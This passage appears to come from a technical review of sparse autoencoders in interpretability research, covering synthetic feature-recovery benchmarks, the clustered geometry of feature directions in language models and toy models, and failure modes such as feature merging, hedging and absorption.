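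Competition between latents matters more as directions overlap more. Vafaii and colleagues repeated the sweep over dimensions with 4,096 latents, and BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap, with only a modest decline. When they removed the interactions between latents, recovery got worse as overlap grew. BeFOND can lower the probability of a latent that looked right at first, while matching pursuit commits to one latent at a time. Matching pursuit is iterative too, so iterative inference alone does not explain BeFOND's higher MCC.

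The other half of the method deals with rare features. For an isolated feature that fires with probability p, the average gradient on its decoder direction is proportional to p, so under plain gradient descent the error shrinks like e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The benchmark's rarest features would therefore need 800 times as long as its most frequent ones for the same proportional reduction in error. Adam, the optimiser used in most SAE training, narrows this gap but does not close it, according to a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues. BeFOND rescales the decoder update to cancel the factor p, but the cancellation is exact only in the idealised case where the model's expected firing statistics match those of the training batch.

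Vafaii and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature in the benchmark. BeFOND beat all the baselines, including BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, on MCC, average F1, and F1 for the rarest quarter of features.

### What does the shortage of latents contribute?

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE cannot represent every feature, but it could still reach an MCC of 1 by learning 4,096 of them exactly, because the score averages over only the 4,096 matched pairs. Having too few latents lowers the score because the loss no longer favours exact features.

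Suppose a latent fires exactly when "dog" is active, and the four breeds below it have no latents of their own. Each breed is active on 20% of the inputs that contain a dog, and all features have strength 1. Least squares then gives the latent a decoder vector of

d_dog + 0.2 (d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)

where d_1 to d_4 are the breeds' directions. If the five directions are perpendicular, this vector has a cosine of 1/√1.16, or 0.93, with d_dog. The exact direction would give a worse reconstruction. Features that fire independently don't cause this problem, because the average contribution of a missing feature is the same whether or not the latent fires, and the decoder bias absorbs it. In SynthSAEBench the hierarchy makes it unavoidable.

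Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that their SAEs mix features for this reason. They argue that a good method should cope with this, since SAEs on language models are always narrower than the true number of features. That is a fair aim for a benchmark, but it weakens their conclusion that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and training dynamics, because even perfect training on the usual loss would not make a narrow SAE recover the planted directions.

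Having too few latents does not fully explain the failures either. Korznikov and colleagues had one latent per feature and still saw most SAEs fail, and the baselines of Vafaii and colleagues did worse than BeFOND at full width. With more latents, an SAE also has to learn the rare features that a narrow one can ignore. Measuring the effect of the shortage alone would require training SAEs of both widths and scoring them on the same frequent features, and none of these papers reports that comparison.

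### Does failure on random directions predict failure on real ones?

Like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Korznikov and colleagues treat synthetic data as a minimum standard. They write that a more realistic test would only be harder, because most SAEs fail when features fire independently. But a more realistic number of dimensions made the problem easier. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 dimensions, where 20 active features produce interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45 times a typical feature's strength. Choi and colleagues planted a similar number of directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, and found generally high recovery across SAE types when firing frequencies were not too unequal.

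A network could make its features easier to recover than random ones by spreading their directions more evenly, or by placing the overlaps between features that are never active together, since two features interfere only when both are active. For example, D dimensions can hold 2D features in opposite pairs along the axes, where the two members of a pair never fire together. Every direction then has a neighbour with an absolute cosine of 1, so ρ_mm has its maximum value. Yet a ReLU encoder can read every coefficient exactly, because one member of each pair gives positive values on its axis and the other gives negative ones. SynthSAEBench has thousands of sibling features that never fire together, but it gives them random directions, which don't take advantage of this.

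Tests with random directions can also make a method look better than it is. The extra loss in ConSDL pushes apart similar directions that fire together. In a large random dictionary, close pairs are so rare that this loss only removes duplicates. If a network used two close directions for features that often occur together, the same loss would make them harder to find.

Some evidence suggests that results on synthetic data carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Matryoshka SAEs also do well, and matching-pursuit SAEs badly, on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. BeFOND leads on both synthetic data and Gemma-2-2B, where its score for selectively editing facts at the largest width was 0.827, against 0.748 for the best SAE baseline with the same amount of training data. ConSDL's gains are smaller on real activations. Its dictionaries agree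 across random seeds with an average cosine of 0.84, only about 2% better than the strongest baseline. Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than recovery of known directions.

TopK's success on synthetic data may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with versions whose decoder directions or encoder weights were held at or near random values. The restricted versions of TopK did nearly as well as the trained one, from which the researchers conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, since they also argue that these tests cannot show whether an SAE has found real features.

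The minimum-standard argument is strongest for problems that don't depend on geometry. Real features also vary widely in frequency and often occur together, so a training method that can't learn rare features from clean synthetic data is unlikely to learn them from a language model. The argument is much weaker for predicting how an SAE handles overlap, because the overlaps in a real network may be easier or harder to handle than random ones.

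## How do feature directions in trained networks differ from random ones?

Feature directions estimated in language models are much less evenly spread than random ones. Many lean towards a few shared axes, and latents that fire in the same documents tend to have similar directions. But these estimates come from SAE decoders, and an SAE can produce clusters even when the network's own directions have none. Some of the best evidence that training itself causes clustering comes from small models, where researchers can read the directions from the weights.

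### Uneven spread in Gemma-2-2B

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They treated each decoder direction as a point in 2,304 dimensions and tested whether the points could have come from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction.

The test uses the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, each of which is the variance along one axis. Even a perfectly isotropic distribution gives slightly unequal eigenvalues when the sample is finite. For N random unit vectors in D dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory puts them between

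(1 − √(D/N))² / D and (1 + √(D/N))² / D

For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between 0.39 and 1.89 times their average, and the hundredth-largest is only about 10% smaller than the largest.

The eigenvalues of the Gemma dictionary instead follow a power law. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 largest on logarithmic axes and found a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, so the hundredth eigenvalue on that line is about a ninth of the first. The slopes were shallower at layer 0 (−0.24) and layer 24 (−0.25), where the hundredth is about a third of the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may squeeze information into fewer components, but say they have not explained why the structure forms.

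The activations were less uneven than the directions, with eigenvalues that fell off more slowly. If all latents had equal variance and fired independently, the activations would have roughly the same spectrum as the dictionary. Because the spectra differ, the latents in the crowded part of the space must fire more weakly or more rarely than the others, or partly cancel one another.

### A shared axis in GPT-2 Small

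Franco and colleagues measured public SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions. They scaled the decoder directions to length one and computed

E = (D/N) **D** **D**ᵀ − I

where I is the identity matrix. E is zero when the directions are exactly isotropic. Its operator norm, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, was between 10 and 55 depending on the layer.

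One sentence in their appendix gives 10 to 55 as the norm of **D** **D**ᵀ, but this can't be right. The eigenvalues of **D** **D**ᵀ add up to 24,576, so their average is 24,576/768 = 32, and the norm, which is the largest eigenvalue, must be at least that. The main text and the results plot both give the range as the norm of E, which is possible. No eigenvalue of E can be below −1, so a norm of 10 or more must come from a positive eigenvalue, which means that the directions crowd along some axis.

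The largest eigenvalue of **D** **D**ᵀ and of the Gram matrix is therefore 32 × 11 = 352 in the most even layer and 32 × 56 = 1,792 in the least even one. For random directions it would be about 32 × (1 + √(768/24,576))², or 44. Dividing this eigenvalue by the number of directions gives the average squared cosine between a direction and the crowded axis. The eigenvalue also sets an upper limit on the effective dimension D_eff, which reaches that limit when all the other eigenvalues are equal.

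| Dictionary | Largest Gram eigenvalue | Average squared cosine with its axis | D_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44 | 0.002 | 745 |
| GPT-2 Small, most even layer | 352 | 0.014 | at most 679 |
| GPT-2 Small, least even layer | 1,792 | 0.073 | at most 155 |

In the least even layer, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.27 with the crowded axis. Much of the dictionary shares this moderate lean. If all the directions lean the same way, this raises the average cosine between pairs by up to 0.07, compared with an average of about zero for random directions.

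The Gemma and GPT-2 results may describe different effects. A covariance matrix leaves out the average of the points, so Li and colleagues' spectrum would not show a component shared by all the directions, whereas Franco and colleagues' norm would. This shared component could arise if the SAE's bias fails to absorb a large average activation. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the results could differ in larger ones.

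### Latents that fire in the same documents

Anthropic researchers noticed in 2023 and 2024 that related latents sit near one another on two-dimensional maps of SAE dictionaries. To measure this, Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which latents of a layer-12 SAE (about 16,000 latents, L0 of 41) fired in the same block of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents, they calculated the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They grouped latents with high phi coefficients into "lobes" without using the latents' directions.

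With the number of lobes set to two, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues tested whether the lobes were also groups of similar directions. They grouped the latents a second time by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on held-out latents. Agreement between the groupings was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels, and the classifier scored 74 standard deviations above its average on random directions. The link is therefore not due to chance, but these figures don't show how strong it is. With 16,000 latents the control results hardly vary, so even a modest link would be many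 standard deviations away from them.

A block of 256 tokens also contains 256 separate activations, so two latents can both fire in most blocks of code without ever firing on the same token. A latent for opening brackets and one for function names might do this. Similar directions cause interference only when both features are active in the same activation, so the lobes don't show that interfering features have similar directions in Gemma.

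Li and colleagues also estimated how tightly the points cluster beyond what the uneven spread explains. They calculated the entropy of the cloud from the distance between each point and its k-th nearest neighbour, then compared it with the entropy of a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. A larger gap means more clustering. This part of the paper is hard to rely on. Li and colleagues write that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but according to the plot's caption, the gap is smaller there. The printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also lacks a factor of ½ before the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. If the code has the same error, part of the difference between layers reflects the overall size of the cloud.

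At the finest scale, Li and colleagues looked for the parallelograms known from word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among the decoder directions. Activations from the model's early layers gave cleaner parallelograms, but only after the team removed irrelevant directions, such as one that tracked word length.

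### Could the SAE have made the clusters?

The main objection to all these measurements is that they describe decoder directions, which are only estimates of the network's feature directions. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the estimates are correct, and Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can also do well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

A small example shows how an SAE could create a cluster from nothing. Take a "dog" feature and four breed features, with five perpendicular directions. A breed is active only when "dog" is, at most one breed is active at a time, and all strengths are 1. An SAE with five latents could learn the five true directions, and would then use two latents for every beagle. It could also learn d_dog and the four combined directions

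(d_dog + d_i) / √2

for the four breeds i. It would then use one latent for every beagle, and the sum of the firing values would fall from 2 to 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a sparsity penalty favours the combined directions.

The nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm is 0 for the true directions and 0.71 for the learned ones, and the effective dimension falls from 5 to 2.1. A researcher who looked only at the decoder would see a tight cluster of dog-related directions. There is some evidence that this happens in real models. Li and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and concluded that many latents are combinations of simpler ones.

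Something similar can happen when a feature needs more than one dimension. If a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, an SAE might use seven latents spaced around it. Neighbouring latents would be 51° apart (a cosine similarity of 0.62), even though the network has a single two-dimensional feature.

The objection is strongest for the lobes. When an SAE merges features, it combines ones that occur together, which would produce the same link between co-occurrence and direction that Li and colleagues found. Their controls, shuffled labels and random vectors, can't rule this out. A better control would be to train an SAE on synthetic activations with random directions and realistic co-occurrence, then check whether its latents also form lobes. SynthSAEBench would suit this test because it includes a hierarchy of features.

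Splitting explains the GPT-2 result less well. A group of g latents with nearly the same direction adds an eigenvalue of about g to the Gram matrix, so it would take about 1,800 near-copies of a single direction to reach 1,792. It seems more likely that most latents share a weak component, which would have the same effect. The SAE could still have created this component, for example by including the direction of a very frequent feature in many latents.

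### Directions that researchers can read from the weights

Some feature directions are known without an SAE. In the last layer of an image classifier, the score for each class is the inner product of the activation with that class's row of weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to study adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The researchers forced classes to overlap by adding a narrow layer before the final one, so that, for example, 100 classes had to share 20 dimensions.

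They report that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap. In their synthetic experiments, the share of attacks on one model that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as the models' geometry became more alike. If training placed directions at random, separately trained models would have unrelated overlaps, so the data must strongly influence which classes end up close together. These models are far simpler than a language model, though, and the synthetic ones have only a few dozen classes.

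A language model's output layer also has one known direction for each token in its vocabulary, and there is some evidence that these directions are evenly spread. Shi and colleagues review work by Liu and others (2025) that treats tokens as the features. If the directions in their toy model are roughly isotropic, the average squared cosine between them is about 1/D, where D is the model's width, and they argue that the loss should then fall in proportion to 1/D. In open-weight language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

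This does not contradict the evidence for local clusters, because tight clusters can still be evenly spread as a whole. The exponent is also indirect evidence, because loss could fall at this rate for reasons unrelated to overlap.

### What the first toy models found

Researchers originally expected training to push directions apart. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Elhage and others at Anthropic in 2022, trained small autoencoders that squeeze a list of feature values f into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

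f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. When features were sparse and independent, these directions formed regular arrangements, such as triangles, pentagons and opposite pairs, with interference that a ReLU can remove.

Elhage and others also tried features that were correlated in pairs. Prieto and colleagues explain why there was no reason to expect useful clusters in this setting. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a positive correlation r. Their sum and difference, each scaled to unit length, have variances 1 + r and 1 − r. If there are half as many dimensions as features, an autoencoder without a ReLU keeps the sum for each pair and drops the difference. Both features then have the same direction, so no decoder can recover which one was active.

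Features can share a direction even when they are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the paper, for two features stored in one dimension. When both features are important and often active, the best solution can give each a weight of about 1/√2, so the model stores only their sum.

### Why correlated features might share directions

Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with words from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and turned each chunk of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which words appeared in it. They trained the autoencoder above on about 1.6 million of these lists, so each word had a known direction w_i, a column of W.

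The autoencoder's estimate for word i is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where the sum runs over all the other words. This sum is the interference. In the standard account it is noise, and training should make the inner products small or negative. But if word j usually appears alongside word i, a positive inner product adds correct evidence that word i is present. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

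For example, two words that always appear together can share one dimension with weights w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2. Each word contributes half of its own estimate and half of the other's, so both estimates are exact. The total squared weight is 1, compared with 2 for separate perpendicular directions.

Without a ReLU, the best autoencoder with m dimensions projects the data onto the m axes along which it varies most, and its total squared weight is m. Storing d features separately, with a ReLU to filter the interference, takes a total squared weight of about d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours having the features share the m axes when m is much smaller than d. Sharing is accurate only if a few axes capture most of the variation, which Prieto and colleagues argue is roughly true of text.

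The months of the year show what the resulting directions look like. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, so the correlations between months form a cycle. If an autoencoder without a ReLU compresses 12 such features into two dimensions, the directions form a circle and the inner product between two months is

(1/6) cos(30° × number of months between them)

Only a sixth of each month's estimate then comes from that month, and the rest comes from other months. The directions of neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87. If all 12 months are active, their contributions cancel, because the cosines around the circle sum to zero.

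In experiments on 12 artificial features with this cycle of correlations, Prieto and colleagues found that autoencoders with a ReLU also learned the circle, with correlated features close together, but only when they had fewer than six dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they arranged the features in opposite pairs, like the earlier toy models. As the number of dimensions approached 12, the feature directions became nearly perpendicular to one another.

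The autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, names, verbs and sports terms formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Month names formed a circle, with "Christmas" near December, and a decoder without a ReLU could still reconstruct the months with an R² of 0.98 (the explained variance for a single word). The evidence for clusters is mostly visual, and two-dimensional maps of this kind preserve neighbours better than distances, so they don't show how small the angles between feature directions are.

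The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on real text the R² was above 0.5, because related words in the same chunk supplied extra evidence. Interference from the other words was constructive in 81% of the chunks that contained "Beatles", meaning it improved the estimate. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the interference and kept the estimate close to zero.

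How much a feature's direction overlaps with others depends on the feature's frequency and on the number of dimensions available. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in an ordered pattern. In a model with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could reconstruct the 522 most frequent words with an R² above 0.5, and another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that level. Presumably, the model did not reconstruct the remaining 5,400 or so words well either way.

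### Clusters of poorly stored features

Prieto and colleagues looked only at words that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, with an R² below 0.3, and found that these also cluster by meaning. In the 200-dimensional model, the science words split into smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the model could only partially reconstruct many of them.

They attribute this to the model learning the main patterns of co-occurrence first and projecting every word onto them. A rare astronomical term ends up near other astronomical terms because it appears in the same articles. The model stores roughly where the word belongs, but not enough to tell whether that particular word was present.

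The true directions here form meaningful clusters even for features that the network barely represents. Meaningful clusters in the output of an interpretability method are therefore weaker evidence of real features than is often assumed. In a synthetic test, a planted dictionary that copied these directions but gave every feature an exact coefficient might include information that the trained network has lost.

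It is less clear how far this applies to language models. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, all the words in a chunk are active at once, while a language model's activation at one token may represent only part of the surrounding text. They also found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which rewards the same kind of storage as the autoencoder's task. Stevinson and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the Wikipedia study, still call it an open question whether networks filter out interference or use it constructively.

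### Features that training keeps apart

Training can also make feature directions overlap less than random ones. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, and which tokens they read from depends on whether certain features are present. Franco and colleagues added one attention head to the toy autoencoder and trained it to respond to a particular pair of features. Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed 10 opposite pairs. With it, those two features became perpendicular to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

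The same thing happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions when the head used 40 of the features. Franco and colleagues suggest that the head first aligns with its most important features, and the others then move away to reduce reconstruction error. If this also happens in language models, the features that later layers use most would have the least crowded directions. In a random dictionary, a feature's importance is unrelated to how much its direction overlaps with others.

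### Separate blocks of features

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of which features interfere. In its example, a model stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and the other two point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it, so rock interferes with paper but not with heads.

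Their main tool is the matrix WWᵀ, which equals **DD**ᵀ for a planted dictionary. In the example, its eigenvalue is 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, so the eigenvalues separate the two groups whatever order the features are in. Each eigenvalue has its own subspace, called an eigenspace, and directions in different eigenspaces are always perpendicular.

To work out when features separate in this way, Ivanov and colleagues use a measure from the first toy models, the number of dimensions that feature i takes up:

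‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ (w_i · w_j)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores ½. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total reaches this limit, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace, and the directions within each eigenspace are evenly spread. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the total was close to the limit in almost all of them.

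The theorem needs the total to be almost exactly at the limit, and a total that is only close is not very informative. For unit vectors that all overlap with the rest to a similar degree, the total is about equal to D_eff. The random dictionary in SynthSAEBench therefore already reaches about 734 out of 768, even though it has no separate blocks. The theorem also allows a single block. An exactly isotropic dictionary has only one eigenvalue, so all its features trivially share one eigenspace.

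The blocks also differ from the clusters in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, where words with related meanings have similar directions. Directions within a block are as spread out as the space allows. The rock-paper-scissors example has a ρ_mm of 0.7 because of its opposite pair and its triangle, but its D_eff is 2.9 out of a possible 3. Ivanov and colleagues have verified the condition for their theorem only in toy models, and they note that separation into eigenspaces has not been measured directly in larger networks.

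They also distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental when a network represents unrelated features that rarely occur on the same input, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, in the same dimensions. It is structural when the shared space represents a relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. An SAE that separated the days into unrelated directions would lose that order.

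### What superposition does not explain

In a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jake Mendel argued that the superposition hypothesis on its own does not explain the geometry of SAE features, including which features are neighbours. If all features were independent, equally frequent and equally important, swapping the directions of "dog" and "parliament" would leave the network's average interference unchanged, so there would be no reason for "dog" to be near "wolf".

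Prieto and colleagues' results partly answer this. When features are correlated, swapping two directions does change the loss, and superposition predicts that related words should be close together when there are few dimensions. But this prediction depends on the statistics of the data as much as on the shortage of dimensions.

Some geometric structure among feature directions does not depend on superposition or correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another, but the network still arranged the cities as a map. A linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities predicted those of the others with an R² of 0.98. Removing everything except the map's two dimensions reduced the network's accuracy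 only from 98% to 93%, while removing just those two dimensions reduced it to 22%.

Prieto and colleagues call the coordinates value-coding features because the network stores a number along each direction instead of whether something is present. The network uses only two feature directions here, roughly north–south and east–west. A researcher who assigned a separate direction to every city would find 1,000 directions with strong clusters around New York and Los Angeles, but those clusters come from the cities' values along the two feature directions.

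## What do sparse autoencoders learn when feature directions cluster?

When planted directions lie close together, an SAE tends to learn latents that mix neighbouring features. The usual encoder computes one inner product per latent, which depends on neighbouring features as well as the latent's own. A decoder direction halfway between two close ones also reconstructs both features fairly well, so separating them lowers the loss only a little. However, features that often fire together can produce similar mixtures even when their directions are perpendicular, so we can't conclude from a mixed latent that the planted directions were close.

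### Reading one of two close directions

Take two unit directions d_1 and d_2 with a positive cosine c, and write s_1 and s_2 for the strengths of the two features on some input. An encoder that reads along d_1 computes

d_1 · a = s_1 + c s_2

Suppose an active feature has a strength between 0.5 and 1.5. The reading can be as high as 1.5c when only feature 2 is active, and it is at least 0.5 when feature 1 is active. A single threshold separates the two cases only when 1.5c is below 0.5, so the cosine c must be below 1/3, which means an angle of more than about 70°. More generally, c must be below the weakest strength divided by the strongest.

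Only positive cosines cause this problem. If c is negative, feature 2 on its own gives a negative reading, which a ReLU sets to zero. In the extreme case, where two features share a single dimension, Shi and colleagues note that the fraction of variance a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

An SAE can do better than reading along d_1, because its encoder and decoder have separate weights. The corrected reading vector is

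w_1 = (d_1 − c d_2) / (1 − c²)

The inner product of w_1 with d_1 is (1 − c²)/(1 − c²) = 1, and with d_2 it is (c − c)/(1 − c²) = 0, so w_1 returns s_1 exactly, regardless of feature 2. However, w_1 has length 1/√(1 − c²), so it amplifies any other disturbance in the activation by that factor.

If the two features never fire together, competition also works. When feature 1 is active, latent 1 reads s_1 and latent 2 reads only c s_1, so without noise, keeping the larger reading picks the correct latent for any c below 1. With noise, it sometimes picks the wrong one. The table compares the three methods. The second column assumes strengths spread uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 and a threshold high enough to ignore feature 2 when it fires alone. The last column assumes strength 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.21, the interference level in SynthSAEBench.

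| Cosine c | Solo firings of feature 1 missed when reading along d_1 | Noise factor of the corrected vector | Wrong choices when the larger reading wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 1.05 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.25 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 2.29 | 14% |

At a cosine of 0.9, the corrected vector raises the noise from 0.21 to 0.48, which is about the strength of the weakest active feature. So moderately close directions are readable if the encoder learns the correction, but very close ones are hard to read under any of these rules.

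### Overlaps that add up

In SynthSAEBench, interference stays near 0.21 because the random cosines have mixed signs and partly cancel. If the cosines of all 34 active features were positive and of typical size, the interference would be about 1.2 times a typical feature strength.

In a cluster, the cosines between feature directions are all positive. Suppose a feature has 20 neighbours at a cosine of 0.3, each firing independently on a quarter of inputs with strength 1. On average, five neighbours are active and add 1.5 to the reading. The encoder's constant can subtract this average but not the variation around it. That variation has a standard deviation of 0.58, so five active neighbours disturb the reading nearly three times as much as 34 active features with random directions.

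A linear encoder can also remove this interference if the directions in the cluster are linearly independent. Its reading vector has to point away from what the neighbours share. For a large cluster where every pair has cosine c, the noise factor approaches 1/√(1 − c), which is 1.2 at c = 0.3 and 3.2 at c = 0.9. This encoder is quite different from the decoder, so clusters favour SAEs that do not force the two to be equal.

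If only one member of the cluster can be active at a time, interference from several members cannot add up, and the encoder only has to avoid activating a latent for the wrong member.

### When one latent for two features lowers the loss

Even a good encoder is no help if the loss favours a mixed decoder direction. Suppose that two features have strength 1, each fires alone with probability q, and both fire together with probability r. An SAE has only one latent for the pair. If its direction is halfway between d_1 and d_2, it reconstructs the activation exactly when both fire and leaves a squared error of (1 − c)/2 when one fires. The expected error is

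q(1 − c)

If the latent instead points along d_1 and fires only for feature 1, the expected error is q + r(1 − c²). The mixture therefore saves

qc + r(1 − c²)

Either qc or r(1 − c²) alone is enough to make merging worthwhile. The term qc comes from the similarity of the two features' directions and is zero when they are perpendicular, while r(1 − c²) comes from the features firing together and is zero when they never do.

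This calculation leaves out the decoder bias, which absorbs the average contribution of an unrepresented feature. With a bias, how often features fire together matters only if it differs from chance.

Closeness also changes how an SAE with too few latents should allocate them. Merging two features that never fire together, each with probability p, into one latent adds p(1 − c) to the loss, where c is their cosine. This frees a latent for another feature, which lowers the total loss if that feature fires with probability above p(1 − c). At a cosine of 0.9, the other feature only has to be more than a tenth as common as each merged one. Larger clusters can be merged too. One latent for ten mutually exclusive features with pairwise cosines of 0.9 can account for 91% of their squared length, so the SAE keeps most of the explained variance but no longer distinguishes the ten features.

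With enough latents, closeness can instead make combined latents less likely, because the sparsity penalty that favoured combined dog-and-breed latents has less effect on close directions. At a cosine of c, a combined latent reduces the firing sum from 2 to √(2 + 2c), a reduction of 0.59 when the directions are perpendicular but only 0.05 at a cosine of 0.9.

### Merging without closeness

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested only the effect of features firing together. They used two perpendicular feature directions in 50 dimensions, gave both features strength 1, and trained an SAE with a single latent. In the basic setup, feature 1 fired on a quarter of the inputs.

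| When feature 2 fires | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| On 20% of inputs, independently of feature 1 | The latent matched d_1, and the decoder bias took up 0.2 d_2 |
| Only with feature 1, on 20% of those inputs | The latent was d_1 plus about a quarter as much d_2 |
| On 20% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of the others | A mixture at a low sparsity penalty, d_1 alone at a penalty 100 times higher |
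| On 10% of inputs with feature 1 and 20% of the others | d_1 minus some of d_2, even at a higher penalty |

The quarter in the second row agrees with theory, since the single direction that best reconstructs those activations without a bias contains 0.236 times as much d_2 as d_1. A higher sparsity penalty can't remove this mixture, because feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does, so including d_2 doesn't make the latent fire more often. An SAE with two latents learned both directions correctly in the cases shown in the last two rows.

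Chanin and colleagues call this effect feature hedging. To look for it in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked whether the old decoder directions had moved more along the new ones than along random ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on style-sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

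The measurement shows that existing latents contained part of a feature that later got its own latent, but not why. A latent lying between two close feature directions would also move when one of them got its own latent, so correlated firing, clustering, or both could explain the result.

### Merging, splitting and absorption

SAEs can also divide features incorrectly when they have plenty of latents. In splitting, several latents represent one feature. Absorption requires a hierarchy, such as a city feature that is active whenever a New York feature is. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, a latent for American cities fails to fire on New York because a more specific latent fires there instead.

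The three failures produce different geometries. The table assumes that the planted directions are perpendicular and, for absorption, that d_1 is the parent feature and d_2 is the child.

| Failure | Decoder | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | One latent lies between two planted directions | Contains a similar mixture |
| Splitting | Several latents lie near one planted direction | Each latent fires on part of that feature's inputs |
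| Absorption | The parent latent is correct, and the child latent lies between d_1 and d_2 | The parent latent subtracts the child's direction |

When the parent and child features are equally strong, a parent encoder of d_1 − d_2 returns 1 if the parent is active alone and 0 if the child is active too. The child latent then has to supply both contributions, so its decoder direction is (d_1 + d_2)/√2. Absorption gets worse as the SAE gets wider, unlike merging, which comes from a shortage of latents and so gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

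Clustered planted directions make signs of feature splitting and absorption ambiguous. Two decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9 could be one split feature or two correctly recovered neighbours. A child latent at 45° to its parent could indicate absorption or match the child's true direction. Comparing the decoder with the planted dictionary distinguishes these cases on synthetic data, but they can't be distinguished from a language model's decoder alone. Merging can also look like successful recovery, because a latent merged from two planted directions with a cosine of 0.9 has a cosine of 0.97 with each.

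Methods that prevent one of these failures can cause another. The inner groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they resist absorption but are prone to merging. Merging adds a positive amount of the child direction to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by changing the weight on the inner groups' loss. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, the two effects nearly cancelled at a weight of 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight about three quarters of the next larger group's improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary and the Matryoshka SAE. They also showed that one weight cannot always balance every feature. Their toy directions were perpendicular, so the useful weight could be different in a cluster.

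### When too few latents may fire

An SAE with one latent per feature can still merge features if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted five perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired on 40% of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2, and one feature had a firing correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the directions exactly. When another SAE started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features gained a positive component along the direction of the feature they were correlated with. With a correlation of −0.4, this component was negative, and without correlation the latents stayed correct. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features.

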